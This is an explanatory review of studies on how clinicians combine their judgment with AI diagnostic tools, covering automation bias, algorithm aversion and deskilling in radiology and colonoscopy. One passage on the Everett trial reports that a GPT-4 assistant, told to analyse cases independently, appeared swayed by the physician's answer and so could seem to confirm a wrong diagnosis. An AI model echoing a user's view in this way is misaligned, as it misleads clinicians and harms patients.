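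Martin (2026) had more success in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* by looking at accuracy and confidence together. He analysed the same 227 radiologists on all 15 findings for which they saw AI predictions, and counted a reading as correct if it was on the same side of 50 percent as the specialists' average. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the less accurate ones gained more. Radiologists also gained more if their confidence matched their accuracy better than that of equally accurate colleagues.

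This makes sense, because a radiologist who is right 90 percent of the time but feels 98 percent sure will see little reason to consult a program. But the effects are small. A difference of one standard deviation in either trait went with a 0.5 to 0.7 percentage point difference in the gain from AI. The result for confidence also became statistically unclear in several of Martin's alternative analyses, including one that used a different measure of how well confidence matched accuracy.

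On this measure, average accuracy rose slightly with AI, from 90.09 to 90.61 percent. This increase doesn't mean much, because most of the 15 findings are rare. Someone who marked every finding absent on every X-ray would have scored roughly 94 percent.

### Distrust or overconfidence

A well-known psychological explanation for why people give programs too little weight is that seeing a program make mistakes puts them off using it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, for example of how well business students would do. Participants could choose whether their bonus depended on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. In later experiments, the same researchers found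 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

Other researchers have had mixed results. In 2017, Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol found no general preference for human advice, but people lost faith faster after bad advice from a computer than after bad advice from a person. Maximilian Germann and Christoph Merkle had people choose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm. Their participants cared about returns, showed no general preference for the human, and were no quicker to give up on the algorithm after a mistake.

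In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that laypeople gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. This is compatible with Dietvorst's results, because these participants had not first seen the algorithm fail. But national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

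Distrust of algorithms was probably not the main problem in the radiology experiment. In the closing survey, only 16 percent of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and only 13 percent thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Kovach and colleagues point out that people also tend to give other people's advice too little weight, so they may underweight an AI's answer for reasons unrelated to algorithms.

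Overconfidence better explains the results of the fact-checking experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that participants responded about as strongly to the AI's predictions as they should have, but relied far too much on their own information. If experts do the same, telling them how accurate the AI is won't help much. They would need to learn how often they themselves are wrong, which radiologists rarely do.

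Trusting the AI more could even do harm. In the example of the faint shadow, the radiologist who gave the AI full weight ended up at 62 percent, much further from the correct 30 percent than the one who largely discounted it. In the mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), someone who trusts an AI more benefits more from the new information it adds, but also makes a larger mistake when it repeats what they already know. The mistake outweighs the benefit if the AI is weak and mostly repeats what they know.

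How much the AI repeats information the person already has therefore matters as much as its accuracy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who always overlook this repetition. In the model, even a weak AI helps when it and the person have little information in common. When they have a moderate amount in common, a weak AI does harm and only a stronger one helps. When they have nearly all of it in common, whichever is better should decide alone. A more capable AI doesn't necessarily have less information in common with the person, because it may just extract more from the same images.

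Alex Moehring, who worked on both the radiology and the fact-checking experiments, suggested two remedies in an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. People could learn to combine evidence better, which he considers hard. Or developers could train a program to focus on what the human isn't already using. Such a program might be less accurate alone but more useful to a radiologist.

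### An older program and a disputed standard

The claim that CheXpert was better than most of the radiologists depends heavily on whose opinion counts as the right answer. When the researchers replaced the five specialists' opinion with the average opinion of the other participants, CheXpert beat only 43 to 48 percent of the participants. The participants may share habits that the specialists don't have, or the specialists may share habits with CheXpert. Most of these findings have no definitive test that could show which group is closer to the truth.

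The small average effect of AI assistance is more robust. When error was measured against the other participants' opinion, AI predictions increased the average error by 0.008 or 0.019, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. When it was measured against the specialists' average probability, not rounded to yes or no, AI predictions reduced the average error by 0.006. These changes are all small compared with an average error of about 0.2.

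The radiologists also knew that they were reading old cases, so their answers couldn't harm anyone. But they were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally diagnosed the same patients, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. A bigger limitation is that they had little time to get used to the program. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) reports in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* that when a hospital system introduced AI for finding blood clots in the lungs, radiologists rejected 30 percent of its positive results at first but only 12 percent by the second year.

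In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind programs like CheXpert, said, "We should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. By the specialists' standard, CheXpert, which dates from 2019, did better for some findings. Hinton's advice was still bad. Radiologists made good use of clinical histories that CheXpert couldn't read, they did better than CheXpert on the cases where its predictions were uncertain, and demand for them has since reached a record.

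A newer program that also read the clinical history might leave radiologists with much less to add. The fact-checking study suggests how quickly this can happen. It estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model two years later. The best division of work between people and the AI would still give people a substantial share of the statements, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

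## When clinicians follow wrong AI answers

In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's predictions too little weight. In other experiments, clinicians accepted wrong AI answers, sometimes in cases they would have got right alone. Some of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from how researchers measure automation bias.

### Why the comparison group matters

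Researchers usually plant errors in some of the AI's answers, then compare participants' accuracy on those cases with that of people who had correct advice or none.

Suppose doctors diagnose 60 percent of cases correctly on their own, 80 percent with correct AI advice and 50 percent with wrong advice. Their accuracy with wrong advice is 30 points lower than with correct advice, but only 10 points lower than without AI. The 30-point gap includes the 20 points that correct advice added, so only the 10-point gap measures the harm of wrong advice relative to having no AI.

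The best-known experiment, from 2023, compared wrong advice only with correct advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had invented the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

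| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

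Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists doesn't show how much the wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy. They might have misclassified many of those images without the system. They also didn't follow it blindly, since they chose a different category in about a fifth of the cases where its suggestion was right.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of the systems hospitals use, and that no patient depended on the answers. It is hard to say which way these differences bias the result, because radiologists might be more careful with real patients, but the frequent errors also gave them more chances to become suspicious.

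### The same images with and without AI

Two later studies included unaided readings and used real software that made its own mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of them, published in July 2026 by a team led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI program that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the program had missed. Readers typically found about ten of these (71 percent) without AI and five or six (39 percent) with it.

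Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these images slightly less when the AI had marked nothing, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This difference seems too small to explain such a large drop on its own.

On 14 healthy mammograms where the program raised a false alarm, the readers cleared 39 percent with AI, up from 21 percent without it. Low scores from the program may have reassured them. In one published example, it marked three areas but rated none above 35 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly marked the image fell from six to two.

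Every reader used the AI in the second round, so both changes could also have come from readers becoming less inclined to call women back for tests by then. That would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women even without the AI, so the 32-point drop may overstate the AI's effect.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by having radiologists use AI for half the scans in each of two sessions. The nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. The software gave a false alarm on 10 of the scans.

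Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at the site of the AI's false alarm. With AI, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of 9. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

The inexperienced readers also gained most from the software, finding 69 percent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. They followed the AI's marks readily, which produced this gain but also led them into errors when the marks were wrong.

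These studies deliberately included many AI errors. Errors are much rarer in ordinary screening, and the overall result can be good. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and those without it found 5.0. If radiologists with AI had often overlooked cancers that the AI missed, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds in their group. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

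### Physicians trained to use AI

A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, used written cases instead of images. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians received unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

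Assessors scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The average was 84.9 percent in the group with sound recommendations and 73.3 percent in the group with planted errors, a gap of 11.6 points. The trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The adjustment uses a statistical model to allow for other differences between the groups, such as one having stronger physicians. It widened the gap, which implies that the group with planted errors had a slight advantage in other respects.

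Both figures average over all six cases, although the AI's recommendations contained errors in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. It would be larger among the physicians who read the flawed recommendations. But some physicians may have noticed an error and then ignored sound advice in later cases, so part of the loss may have come from trusting the AI too little.

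Like the mammography experiment, this trial had no group without AI. An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives a rough idea of what such a group might have scored. Physicians in Pakistan who had also been trained to use AI scored 42.6 percent with conventional resources and 71.4 percent when they could also consult a language model. Physicians in the later trial scored 73.3 percent even when half of the AI recommendations they received were corrupted. This is weak evidence because the cases may have differed in difficulty and the physicians in skill, but it suggests that flawed advice may have taken away much of AI's benefit without lowering scores below what physicians would have achieved without AI.

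### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same harm

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that any wrong information harms reasoning. If so, calling the result automation bias is misleading, because an error in a textbook or bad advice from a colleague might have done as much damage.

A control group that received the same errors from a human adviser could test whether it matters that the advice comes from AI. If that group did equally badly, warnings about AI in particular would not address the cause. If it did better, that would mean physicians are less critical of advice from a machine. A complete experiment would also need a group that received no advice, to show how physicians do on their own.

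Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) nearly ran this control in *Do as AI say*. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but half of the participants read that they came from an AI and the rest that they came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received wrong advice on two randomly chosen X-rays.

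Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the other physicians were about 38 points less accurate. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no clear difference to accuracy, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it just as much.

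This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, at least for short written suggestions. It doesn't settle whether a long, fluent answer from a language model is more persuasive than a colleague's. Even if the two are equally persuasive, doctors' tendency to follow wrong advice would cause more errors if a hospital attached AI advice to every case, because doctors consult colleagues about only a few cases, usually after looking for themselves.

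Gaube and colleagues also report that 28 percent of the radiologists, whom they describe as susceptible, got both X-rays with wrong advice wrong. Another 28 percent, whom they describe as critical, got both right. Two cases per person are too few to identify radiologists who are especially easy to mislead, because 25 percent would fall into each group by luck if every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice.

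### When physicians with AI do worse than the AI alone

Physicians also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In the earlier trial from Pakistan, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it.

The gap was larger in Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Ninety-seven participants, most of them kidney specialists, worked on difficult written cases and could name up to three diagnoses for each. They included the correct diagnosis 37.2 percent of the time without AI and 57.5 percent with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 percent. Physicians corrected their first answer in only 85 of the 178 cases where it was wrong and GPT-5's was right.

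By contrast, only one correct answer out of 69 became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 are probably all the correct first answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right. If so, this rate understates automation bias, and the published figures don't show how often clinicians gave in when they were right and GPT-5 was wrong.

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since revised), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues studied what physicians leave out by asking 101 generalists to write plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, but worse than leading models alone. They often omitted appropriate tests or treatments that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own or GPT-5.4's, so the physicians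 also contributed things that the model had missed.

The scoring favours long, complete plans, which may exaggerate the physicians' disadvantage. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which generalists might not think they need to spell out. That objection doesn't apply to the kidney cases, where the answer was a diagnosis.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) came closer to closing the gap with a different way of working with the AI. They built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with the physician's and commented on where the two differed.

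| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |

The AI had the highest average score in every row, but its lead over the assisted physicians in the last row was small enough that it could be due to chance. The rows can't be compared because the trials used different scores.

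### How the same physicians can trust AI too little and too much

A dermatology study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026), found both mistakes in the same people. In the study, 46 physicians each received 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

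Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched to its answer 64 percent of the time. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician gave up the correct answer 35 percent of the time. The citations made a large difference:

| | Switched to CORA's correct answer | Gave up their own correct answer |
|---|---|---|
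| At least one citation seemed supportive | 93 of 121 | 15 of 23 |
| No citation seemed supportive | 17 of 50 | 2 of 25 |

Chanda and colleagues consider the 15 of 23 a key safety risk. The figure is worrying for those cases, but physicians were still more likely to be right if they followed CORA. When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, CORA was right in 121 of these disagreements and the physician in 23, or about five times as often. Without such a citation, CORA was still right twice as often as the physician, yet physicians mostly kept their own answers. They kept 23 correct answers this way but missed 33 that they could have gained by switching.

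Based on the published counts, a physician who copied CORA every time would have been right on 87.5 percent of the questions, but would also have accepted all of its errors. So accepting some wrong answers doesn't prove that clinicians trust an AI too much. They trust it too much if they follow it in cases where it is less likely to be right than they are, and a test that counts only the AI's errors can't show whether they do.

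Experiments that plant errors in the AI's answers make this problem worse, because they include more errors than participants have reason to expect. A radiologist who has just seen ten correct suggestions may reasonably follow the eleventh, but she would be right to follow the AI less often if she knew that nearly a third of the remaining suggestions would be wrong.

A physician's confidence also affects how underweighting plays out. Suppose a radiologist gives a finding a 45 percent chance, and the AI's prediction is evidence of 9 to 1 that it is present, but the AI is wrong. With the weights estimated for the chest X-ray readers, her new log-odds are

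0.26 × 2.20 − 0.88 × 0.20 = 0.40

which is a probability of about 60 percent. She has given the AI only about a quarter of the weight its evidence deserves, but still accepts its error because she was so unsure. A colleague who started at 20 percent would only reach 34 percent and would keep her answer, even if the AI was right. The same low weight makes the unsure radiologist follow a wrong prediction and the confident one reject a correct prediction.

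Confidence protects clinicians less against wrong AI answers when it comes from overlooking something. In the aneurysm study, most of the ratings that rose with AI were for arteries that readers had rated certainly clear without it. The readers may not have considered the spot until the software marked it. A radiologist who has already examined a bulge and decided it is a normal branch has a reason to reject the mark.

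The response format also affects whether clinicians follow wrong AI answers. The chest X-ray readers answered on a slider, so they could shift slightly towards a wrong prediction without changing their recommendation. In the mammography experiment, radiologists had to choose one category and the AI suggested one, so a radiologist undecided between two neighbouring categories could not move partway towards the AI's answer.

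Some AI mistakes are also easier to catch than others. A radiologist can look at a marked area and dismiss it, which helps explain why very experienced readers resisted false alarms about aneurysms. If the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to check. As Sánchez suggests, checking an AI's diagnosis of a written case takes much the same reasoning as making one from scratch, so a busy physician has little chance of telling a good suggestion from a bad one.

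Clinicians may also act on an AI's answer without believing it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainees in breast imaging sometimes chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate, but in 19.4 percent of those cases they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. An experiment that recorded only the category would have missed these changes.

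Experts follow wrong AI advice less often than less experienced clinicians, but they also reject more advice in general, according to the 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), professors accepted 66 percent of AI diagnoses that differed from their own, while senior residents accepted 84 percent. When the professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was right in only 11 of 26 cases.

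### Training, explanations and warnings

Both trials in Pakistan trained all their participants, so neither can show whether training works. The later one shows only that flawed AI recommendations can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. Testing whether training helps would require giving the same flawed recommendations to trained and untrained physicians.

Explaining the AI's recommendations has done less than hoped to stop clinicians from following wrong ones. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. An explanation helps clinicians catch a wrong answer only if it looks less convincing than the explanation for a right one.

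CORA's citations partly met that condition. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when a majority thought at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8 percent when they didn't. But in about 11 of CORA's 24 errors on these questions, a majority thought at least one citation supported the wrong answer.

Any warning signal directs attention to the answers it marks as doubtful and makes people less careful about the others. Physicians resisted CORA's errors 92 percent of the time when no citation seemed to support the answer, and 35 percent of the time when one did. The study can't prove that the citations caused this difference, because physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, and those already convinced by it may have rated them more generously. The figures also come from only 48 decisions.

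A simpler approach is to warn people that the AI makes errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) asked 175 students to play clinicians and classify tissue samples with AI help. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time, told another that it was correct 80 percent of the time, and gave a third no information. Students warned about errors adopted less of the AI's bias. But students sorting coloured cells have no expertise to fall back on, and a general warning doesn't identify which answers a physician should doubt. If it makes physicians reject more of the AI's advice overall, they will reject correct answers too.

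Another common suggestion is that physicians should commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared this with showing the AI's answer first. Overall scores were similar, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right in that trial, so physicians benefited from following it, and the results provide little evidence about whether answering first protects them from its errors.

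In the trial, the researchers instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the physician's answer influenced its analysis anyway. A physician who asks for a second opinion on a mistaken diagnosis may therefore receive apparent confirmation of it. To prevent this, the software would have to produce its answer before receiving the physician's.

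## How reliance and unaided skill change with long use

Researchers studying wrong AI answers usually observe a clinician for a few hours, but a hospital may use the same program for years. Clinicians may become more or less willing to accept its answers over that time, and their ability to work without it may also change. For example, a radiologist may accept more of a program's findings because they keep proving right, yet read just as well as before when the software is down. Researchers need cases where the AI was wrong to find out whether clinicians accept too much, and cases where it was unavailable to find out whether they have lost skill.

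### Fewer rejected alerts for lung clots

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis studied software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists at eight sites of an American hospital system. The sites introduced the software between August 2019 and July 2022, and slightly more than half of the scans date from after its introduction.

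When the software finds a possible clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a heat map over the spot. It flagged about 11 percent of scans. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of these findings in the first year and 12 percent in the second, after which the rate stayed roughly level. They diagnosed a clot in 2 to 3 percent of the scans the software did not flag, and this rate hardly changed.

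Radiologists still differed from each other in the fifth year. Those most inclined to disagree with the software rejected about half of the clots it flagged, while the median radiologist rejected almost none. Some of this spread is probably chance, because the average radiologist saw only 30 to 40 flagged scans over the whole period. Women rejected 11.6 percent of flagged clots and men rejected 18.0 percent. Years of experience made no clear difference.

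The fall from 30 to 12 percent fits two very different stories. Radiologists may have learned which alerts to trust, for example by hearing later that a patient did have a clot. Or they may have stopped checking alerts carefully. Suppose that every 100 flagged scans include 85 real clots and 15 false alarms:

| | Flags rejected | Real clots rejected | False alarms accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
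| First year | 30 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Second year, after learning | 12 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Second year, with over-deference | 12 | 6 | 9 | 15 |

The rejection rate is the same in both versions of the second year, although a radiologist who learned makes a fifth as many mistakes.

Radiologists may also accept more false alarms for reasons other than over-deference to the AI. More than 30 percent of patients with an untreated embolism die, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those who get treatment, so a radiologist can have good reason to accept a doubtful flag, even though the blood thinners used as treatment can cause serious bleeding. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that fear of being sued for a missed clot may have made radiologists more likely to agree with the AI, whatever they believed about the scan.

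The average could have fallen even if no individual radiologist changed. In the period with AI, radiologists appear in the data for only 1.7 years on average, so many of those who read scans in the second year were probably not in the data in the first.

Other hospital records are inconclusive. If radiologists had accepted more flags and nothing else had changed, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot would have risen by about 2 percentage points. That share stayed near 10 percent, but it ranged from 7 to 14 percent over the years, which could hide a change of that size. Patients' death rates also stayed about the same, but clots cause only some of those deaths.

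### What the follow-up scans can show

Later scans of the same patients might show whether the radiologist or the software was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the software, 1,375 (3.8 percent) had another within 30 days. The published percentages and test statistics imply that the radiologist had rejected a clot flagged by the software in only 26 of them. On the second scan, the radiologist and the software agreed that 17 of these 26 patients had no clot and that 8 had one. In another 48 patients, the radiologist had found a clot on the first scan and the software had not. On the second scan, both found no clot in 26 of these 48.

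The follow-up results don't establish that radiologists were right to reject about two-thirds of the flags. A clot can form or dissolve within a month, particularly if the patient takes blood thinners after a diagnosis. Doctors also order second scans for patients who worry them, so the few patients who had one may not resemble the rest. Whoever read the second scan could again see the software's answer, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The results also aren't broken down by year, so they can't show whether radiologists' decisions improved.

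Researchers could separate learning from over-deference by taking a random sample of flagged scans from each year and asking specialists to read them without seeing the alert or the original report. They could then calculate the shares of real clots and false alarms that radiologists had accepted. In the example, learning raises acceptance of real clots from 82 to 100 percent and of false alarms from 0 to 20 percent, while over-deference raises these rates to 93 and 60 percent. Researchers would have to follow the same radiologists from year to year, so that staff turnover couldn't produce the result.

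Even this wouldn't show how well the radiologists could read without the software, because the hospitals left it on.

### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

Colonoscopy provides better evidence on unaided skill. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI programs mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

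At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced such a program in a trial that used it on some days and not on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the days without AI to see whether the doctors' own detection had changed. The 19 endoscopists had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

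In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). In about three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4 percent), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate was 25.3 percent in the 734 examinations done with AI during the same months.

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations after introducing AI, compared with 795 before. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study did not record how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford who reviewed the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important because inspection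 time can strongly affect detection.

Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Detection was still lower in the second period after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether the patient was at least 60. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the adjustment may have missed other differences.

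The detection rate with AI suggests that something besides skill may have changed. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points on average. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. Having less time, or patients with fewer adenomas, would explain why the later rates were low both with and without AI.

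Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI had made the doctors worse at unaided detection, and that using it restored only part of what they had lost. If so, some randomised trials may exaggerate AI's benefit because the comparison group, who worked without AI, had already come to depend on it. Zhou points out that this depends on each trial's design, including whether the comparison group had used AI before.

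A control group could have distinguished between these explanations. If detection had also fallen that winter at centres that never received AI, the cause would probably have been the patients, the workload or, as Sánchez suggests, the season.

Two other measures didn't fall significantly, but this is weaker evidence against a real loss of skill than the common criticism reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) suggests. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20 percent, almost exactly the same relative drop as in the detection rate. The drop wasn't statistically significant because the number of adenomas varies so much between patients. The number of advanced adenomas didn't fall, but these are larger or more abnormal growths, and doctors whose attention had slipped slightly might still notice them.

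The Polish study is decent evidence that detection fell in early 2022, but weak evidence that AI caused the fall. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors said the study was designed to generate hypotheses and called for better trials.

### No decline in Japan or Norway

A larger study from a single Japanese centre found no loss of skill. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

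They tracked each group of doctors with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether performance is drifting. In its simplest form, the total after n examinations is

Sₙ = (x₁ − p) + (x₂ − p) + … + (xₙ − p)

where x is 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma and 0 if not, and p is the expected detection rate. The total climbs as long as the doctor does better than expected, and falls if they do worse. In examinations without AI, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before AI arrived improved over time. Those who had started below 25 percent showed no significant change.

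Over three years, doctors may improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

The matching may not have made the two groups of patients comparable either. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors had found significantly more invasive cancers without AI (31) than with it (16). They suspect that AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that these cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, so the two groups probably differed in some unmeasured way. That is plausible, but it also makes the study's other comparisons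 less reliable.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens when doctors stop having AI to help them. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

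| Group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. AI also didn't improve these doctors' detection while it was on. If they largely ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

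Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's senior researchers, think the results may conflict because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the Japanese doctors were also still using AI on other days, and their unaided detection held up for three years. The unusual winter in Poland explains the conflict at least as well.

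The three studies suggest that experienced endoscopists are unlikely to have a large, lasting loss of unaided skill, though a smaller or temporary loss remains possible. Any loss also has to be weighed against the improvement in detection while AI is in use. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the American veterans' health system, adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that received AI and fell slightly at the others, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

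### Less searching, less practice or less effort

If AI does weaken unaided performance, one reason may be that doctors search less actively because they expect the program to mark whatever matters. In a 2022 eye-tracking experiment, Troya and colleagues showed endoscopists videos of colonoscopies and found that their eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on. They also mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. In a letter to the journal about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov conclude that doctors with AI look for its markings instead of for polyps. This could explain the Polish result only if the narrower search persisted on days without AI, and nobody measured eye movements on those days.

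Skill may also fade through lack of practice. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and focus on other parts of the job. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching for polyps and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues point to aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

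Lack of practice is a poor explanation for the Polish figures. The doctors performed 648 examinations without AI in the second period, about four-fifths as many as in the first. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like while still practising this often. The explanation would be more plausible in a hospital that used AI for every patient for years.

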